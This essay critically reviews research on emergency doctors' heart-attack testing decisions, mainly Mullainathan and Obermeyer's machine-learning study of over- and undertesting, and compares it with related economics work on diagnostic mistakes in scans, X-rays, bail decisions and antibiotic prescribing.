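Mullainathan and Obermeyer show how badly the model's predictions could mislead. Doctors had found 266 positive cases in the held-out data. Taken at face value, the predictions implied another 2,738 among the untested high-risk patients. That would mean doctors missed about 91% of all blockages, which is not believable.

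The likely explanation is that doctors had information the model lacked. The researchers checked this using ECGs, which they had left out of the main model because only 29% of patients had one. Among patients with the same predicted risk, ST elevation, an ECG pattern that strongly suggests a heart attack, made testing 7 percentage points more likely. It also made a test 25 points more likely to lead to treatment, so doctors were right to use the ECG when deciding whom to test.

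The researchers then built a second model that included the ECG traces. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients with an ECG, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The ECG may not be the only reason, because according to the appendix, the second model also learned from adverse events in untested patients and had an input for whether each patient was tested. Either change could lower the predictions for untested patients even if the ECG contained no useful information. Still, the result supports the conclusion that the first model overestimated untested patients' risk.

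### What happened to the untested patients

Of all the untested patients who were eligible for treatment, 1.1% had an adverse event within 30 days. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared this with a 2% threshold from rules that emergency doctors use to decide whom to test. By that standard, doctors were right not to test everybody.

Among untested patients in the highest of ten predicted-risk groups, however, 15.6% had an adverse event, and in the next group 6.8% did. The four highest groups, which held 6.9% of untested patients, all had adverse event rates high enough to merit considering a test.

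The 15.6% is based on only about 14 adverse events, because the highest group contained just 0.15% of the untested, or roughly 90 visits in the held-out data. The top two groups together contained about 540 visits and had a rate of 8.3%, which is more reliable and still four times the threshold.

It seems unlikely that doctors recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for an invasive procedure. The researchers had excluded patients with a recorded reason against treatment, along with untested patients who had a positive troponin result or a diagnosis of heart damage. The high-risk patients who remained were 58.5 years old on average, about the same age as tested patients (57.8) and ten years younger than those with a recorded reason against treatment.

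They also used the fact that a doctor who suspects a heart attack will order an ECG even for a frail patient, because the result guides the choice of drugs and monitoring. In the highest-risk quarter, 7.5% of untested patients had an adverse event, compared with 4.3% of those who also had no ECG. The lower rate suggests that doctors had suspected heart trouble in some of the patients they left untested, but the remaining 4.3% suggests that they missed it in others.

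That 4.3% is imprecise. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that it is significantly above 2%, but a similar appendix table, which uses fifths instead of quarters, gives 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 8%.

A high event rate also doesn't prove that a test would have helped. People with a high predicted risk of heart attack tend to be ill in other ways, and a death from any cause counted as an event. Some patients may have developed a blockage after they went home. The study's formal argument relies on the assumption that events unrelated to a blockage are equally likely for every patient. If they are more likely for patients with a high predicted risk, a group's event rate could exceed 2% without any missed heart attacks.

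### When a patient happens to arrive

A randomised trial could settle whether testing helps these patients by testing some of them at random and comparing their survival with that of the others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for a similar comparison in existing records. Patients arrive at all hours, and the staff on duty vary in how readily they suspect a heart attack. For example, a triage nurse, who sees patients first, may notice that a man with chest pain is sweating and tell the doctor, or may assume the weather is the cause.

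For each patient, the researchers calculated the shift's testing rate from all the other patients on that shift, so the patient's own test could not affect the rate. They compared patients who arrived at the same hour on the same day of the week. The analysis used 123,289 first visits.

Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. Among patients with a high predicted risk, however, one-year mortality was 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third. Looking only at the average for all patients would have missed this apparent benefit of additional testing.

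This comparison is fair only if the shifts received similar patients and affected their survival only through testing. The first condition seems roughly true. Patients on different shifts were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease, and their predicted risk differed only slightly.

The second condition is harder to defend. A nurse who notices the sweating man may also get him blood thinners sooner or have him watched more closely. The researchers reply that better care overall would help all patients, while the benefit appeared only in those at high risk of a heart attack. But other improvements in heart care would help those same patients, and the reply doesn't rule them out. In the same analysis, patients with the lowest predicted risk did slightly worse on high-testing shifts. Needless tests may have harmed them, or the shifts may have differed in some other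 way.

The benefit is also surprisingly large. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on the quarter of shifts with the most testing, and 5.8% on the quarter with the least. If 26.5 more tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths, about one in 11 additional tests saved a life within a year. Since about 43% of tests in this group lead to treatment, treatment would have to save more than one in five people who receive it. The study's own cost calculations assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm, which would mean treatment saves about one in 20. The estimate has a wide margin of error, so the true benefit could be much smaller and still be worthwhile.

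The amount of undertesting is equally uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the hospital should add tests equal to between 15.6% and 99.5% of its current number. The lower figure covers only the risk group in which they found a reduction in deaths. For the higher figure, they apply the cost figures for tested patients to untested patients, which brings back the problem of hidden information.

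### Stents, the 2% threshold and a single hospital

Counting only stents and bypass surgery as positive results could bias the estimate of overtesting in either direction. Cardiologists may insert stents that patients don't need. Trials have found, for example, that stents do not prolong life in people with stable, long-standing heart disease. Useless tests that lead to such stents are counted as positive, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because a test that finds a problem but leads only to a change of drugs is counted as negative, though it may have helped the patient. Neither objection applies to the finding of undertesting, which relies on later events and deaths.

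The 2% threshold reflects what doctors' own guidelines treat as too risky, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer do not claim that it is the best cut-off. When they checked it against the cost standard, they found that untested patients whose tests would cost $150,000 per life-year had an adverse event rate of at least 3.4%, so the cost standard supports testing fewer patients. The top two risk groups, at 8.3%, exceed both thresholds, but a group at 2.5% would count as undertested only under the 2% threshold.

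These findings all come from one teaching hospital. Its records miss non-fatal heart attacks treated at other hospitals, including a large one two blocks away, so the true event rates may be higher.

To check their results, the researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States. They judged 52.6% of tests wasteful and estimated that doctors should add tests equal to at least 17.9% of the current number. This helps confirm the overtesting result, but the evidence for undertesting is weaker because insurance claims contain no ECGs, troponin results or shift times. The published rates are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an adverse event rate of 5.3% for all untested Medicare patients. It also reports that 3.8% of the highest-risk patients had a diagnosed event and another 1.5% died, which adds up to the same 5.3%. If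 both figures are right, the patients the model flagged did no worse than the average untested patient.

### Which clues doctors missed

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used their data to study how doctors went wrong. They built a series of risk models, from simple to complex, and checked how well each predicted test results and doctors' decisions. A model with 224 variables was best at predicting which tests would lead to treatment, but one with only 49 was best at predicting whom doctors would test. The information found only in the larger model helped predict test results but not doctors' decisions. Doctors seem to use a few strong clues fairly well and to neglect many weak ones. A behavioural model trained at this hospital would also give those weak clues too little weight.

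Doctors also seem to give some clues too much weight. Patients with chest pain, the textbook symptom, were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk.

These errors matter for policies that pay doctors to test less. On low-testing shifts, needless testing fell from 3.0% to 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, but testing of the highest-risk patients fell by almost the same proportion. In a conservative simulation of better targeting, the number of tests fell by 47%, and 29% of the simulated tests went to patients whom doctors currently don't test.

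### Other ways to detect mistakes

Economists have tried to separate mistakes from hidden information and differing values in several other ways. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) examines CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. It uses 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients to estimate the level of risk at which each doctor begins to order scans. It estimates that 84% of doctors scanned patients for whom the cost exceeded the benefit.

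Ordering scans for the wrong patients did more harm than ordering too many. Ending overtesting would raise the net benefit of scanning by 60%, while giving the recorded risk factors their proper weight would raise it by more than 300%, mainly by finding clots in patients who are not scanned now. However, Abaluck and colleagues had to infer what scans of these patients would have shown. Mullainathan and Obermeyer object that this inference is valid only if the record contains everything relevant to the patient's risk. The ECG results show how inaccurate such an inference could be in their own setting.

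We can't tell from yield alone whether more scanning is worthwhile. Radiology Business' *PE CT studies have risen nearly 50% in recent years* reports that emergency departments increased their use of CT scans for pulmonary embolism by as much as 49% in seven years, while the yield stayed largely unchanged. Doctors may have been finding clots they used to miss, or more small clots that did not need treatment.

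Doctors can also differ in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and modelled each one as estimating the patient's true risk with some error. A radiologist who knows her estimates are unreliable may sensibly diagnose pneumonia on weaker suspicion, to avoid missing disease. Her high diagnosis rate is then a reasonable response to limited skill, although it looks like the result of a bad incentive.

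Limited skill of this kind doesn't easily explain the outcomes of the untested heart patients. Suppose a doctor knows how unreliable her impressions are, uses the record correctly and leaves a patient untested only when the true risk, given what she knows, is below 2%. Then the average risk among her untested patients must be below 2% in every group that the record can define. A rate of 8.3% in such a group suggests that doctors were not using the record correctly, if the events reflect missed blockages.

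Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that researchers need two kinds of assumption to prove from records that a doctor made a mistake. They must limit which facts about a patient can affect how much the doctor values a test, because otherwise differing values could explain almost any pattern of testing. They must also limit what could be true of the untested patients, because otherwise information missing from the records could explain the pattern.

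The heart-attack study uses adverse events for the second purpose. For the first, Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume that doctors value finding a blockage equally in all patients who could have treatment. That assumption may fail for patients with chest pain. Missing a heart attack in a patient with the textbook symptom is hard to defend in court, so a doctor might test these patients at a lower risk while judging that risk correctly. The doctor would then seem to have misjudged the risk, but would actually be responding to a private benefit, legal protection, that varies between patients.

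Rambachan applied his test for systematic mistakes to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. He found that at least 20% of the judges made such mistakes about who would fail to return to court. Letting an algorithm decide only where these mistakes occurred never made the results worse. Replacing the judges entirely could make the results up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily detention was weighted against missed court dates. Likewise, a hospital that finds errors in how doctors test the highest- and lowest-risk patients has no reason to let an algorithm decide for the patients in between.

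Some medical settings avoid the problem of missing outcomes. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) studied Danish family doctors who sent a urine sample to the laboratory for a suspected urinary infection but had to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before the result came back. The researchers could therefore see who had a bacterial infection whether or not the doctor had prescribed, but only for patients whose doctors sent a sample.

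This let them estimate skill and values separately for each clinic. Over a third of doctors did not use the information in the patient's records. Doctors also differed in how they weighed curing a patient against the harm that antibiotics do by breeding resistant bacteria. In a simulation, giving doctors a model's predictions reduced prescriptions by 25.4% and the number of infections treated by 13.2%. When the simulation instead achieved the same fall in prescriptions by persuading doctors to care more about resistance, the number of infections treated fell by 20.0%. Better information did less harm because it helped doctors choose which prescriptions to drop.

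### What outcomes cannot decide

Outcomes can show how many heart attacks a test would find and roughly how many deaths it would prevent, but not how much preventing a death is worth. The share of tests counted as wasted in the heart-attack study depends on that judgement. If a life-year is worth $100,000, the bottom four-fifths of tests in the table cost too much. At $200,000, only the bottom two-fifths do.

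False alarms also need a value. A false positive CT scan for a lung clot can lead to months of blood thinners and a risk of serious bleeding, so someone has to decide how many false positives are acceptable for each real clot found. Ribers and Ullrich found that the best way to use their model depended on how much weight society gives to antibiotic resistance. The average doctor in their study counted the harm from one prescription as slightly more than half the benefit of curing one patient, and laboratory results can't show whether that proportion is right.

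The heart-attack study counts only the benefits of treatment, so it gives no value to a negative result, though many patients would. A stress test costs about $4,000, so for someone almost certain to test negative, it is worth the money only if the reassurance is worth nearly that much. A man whose brother has just died of a heart attack may think it is, though his doctor or insurer may disagree.
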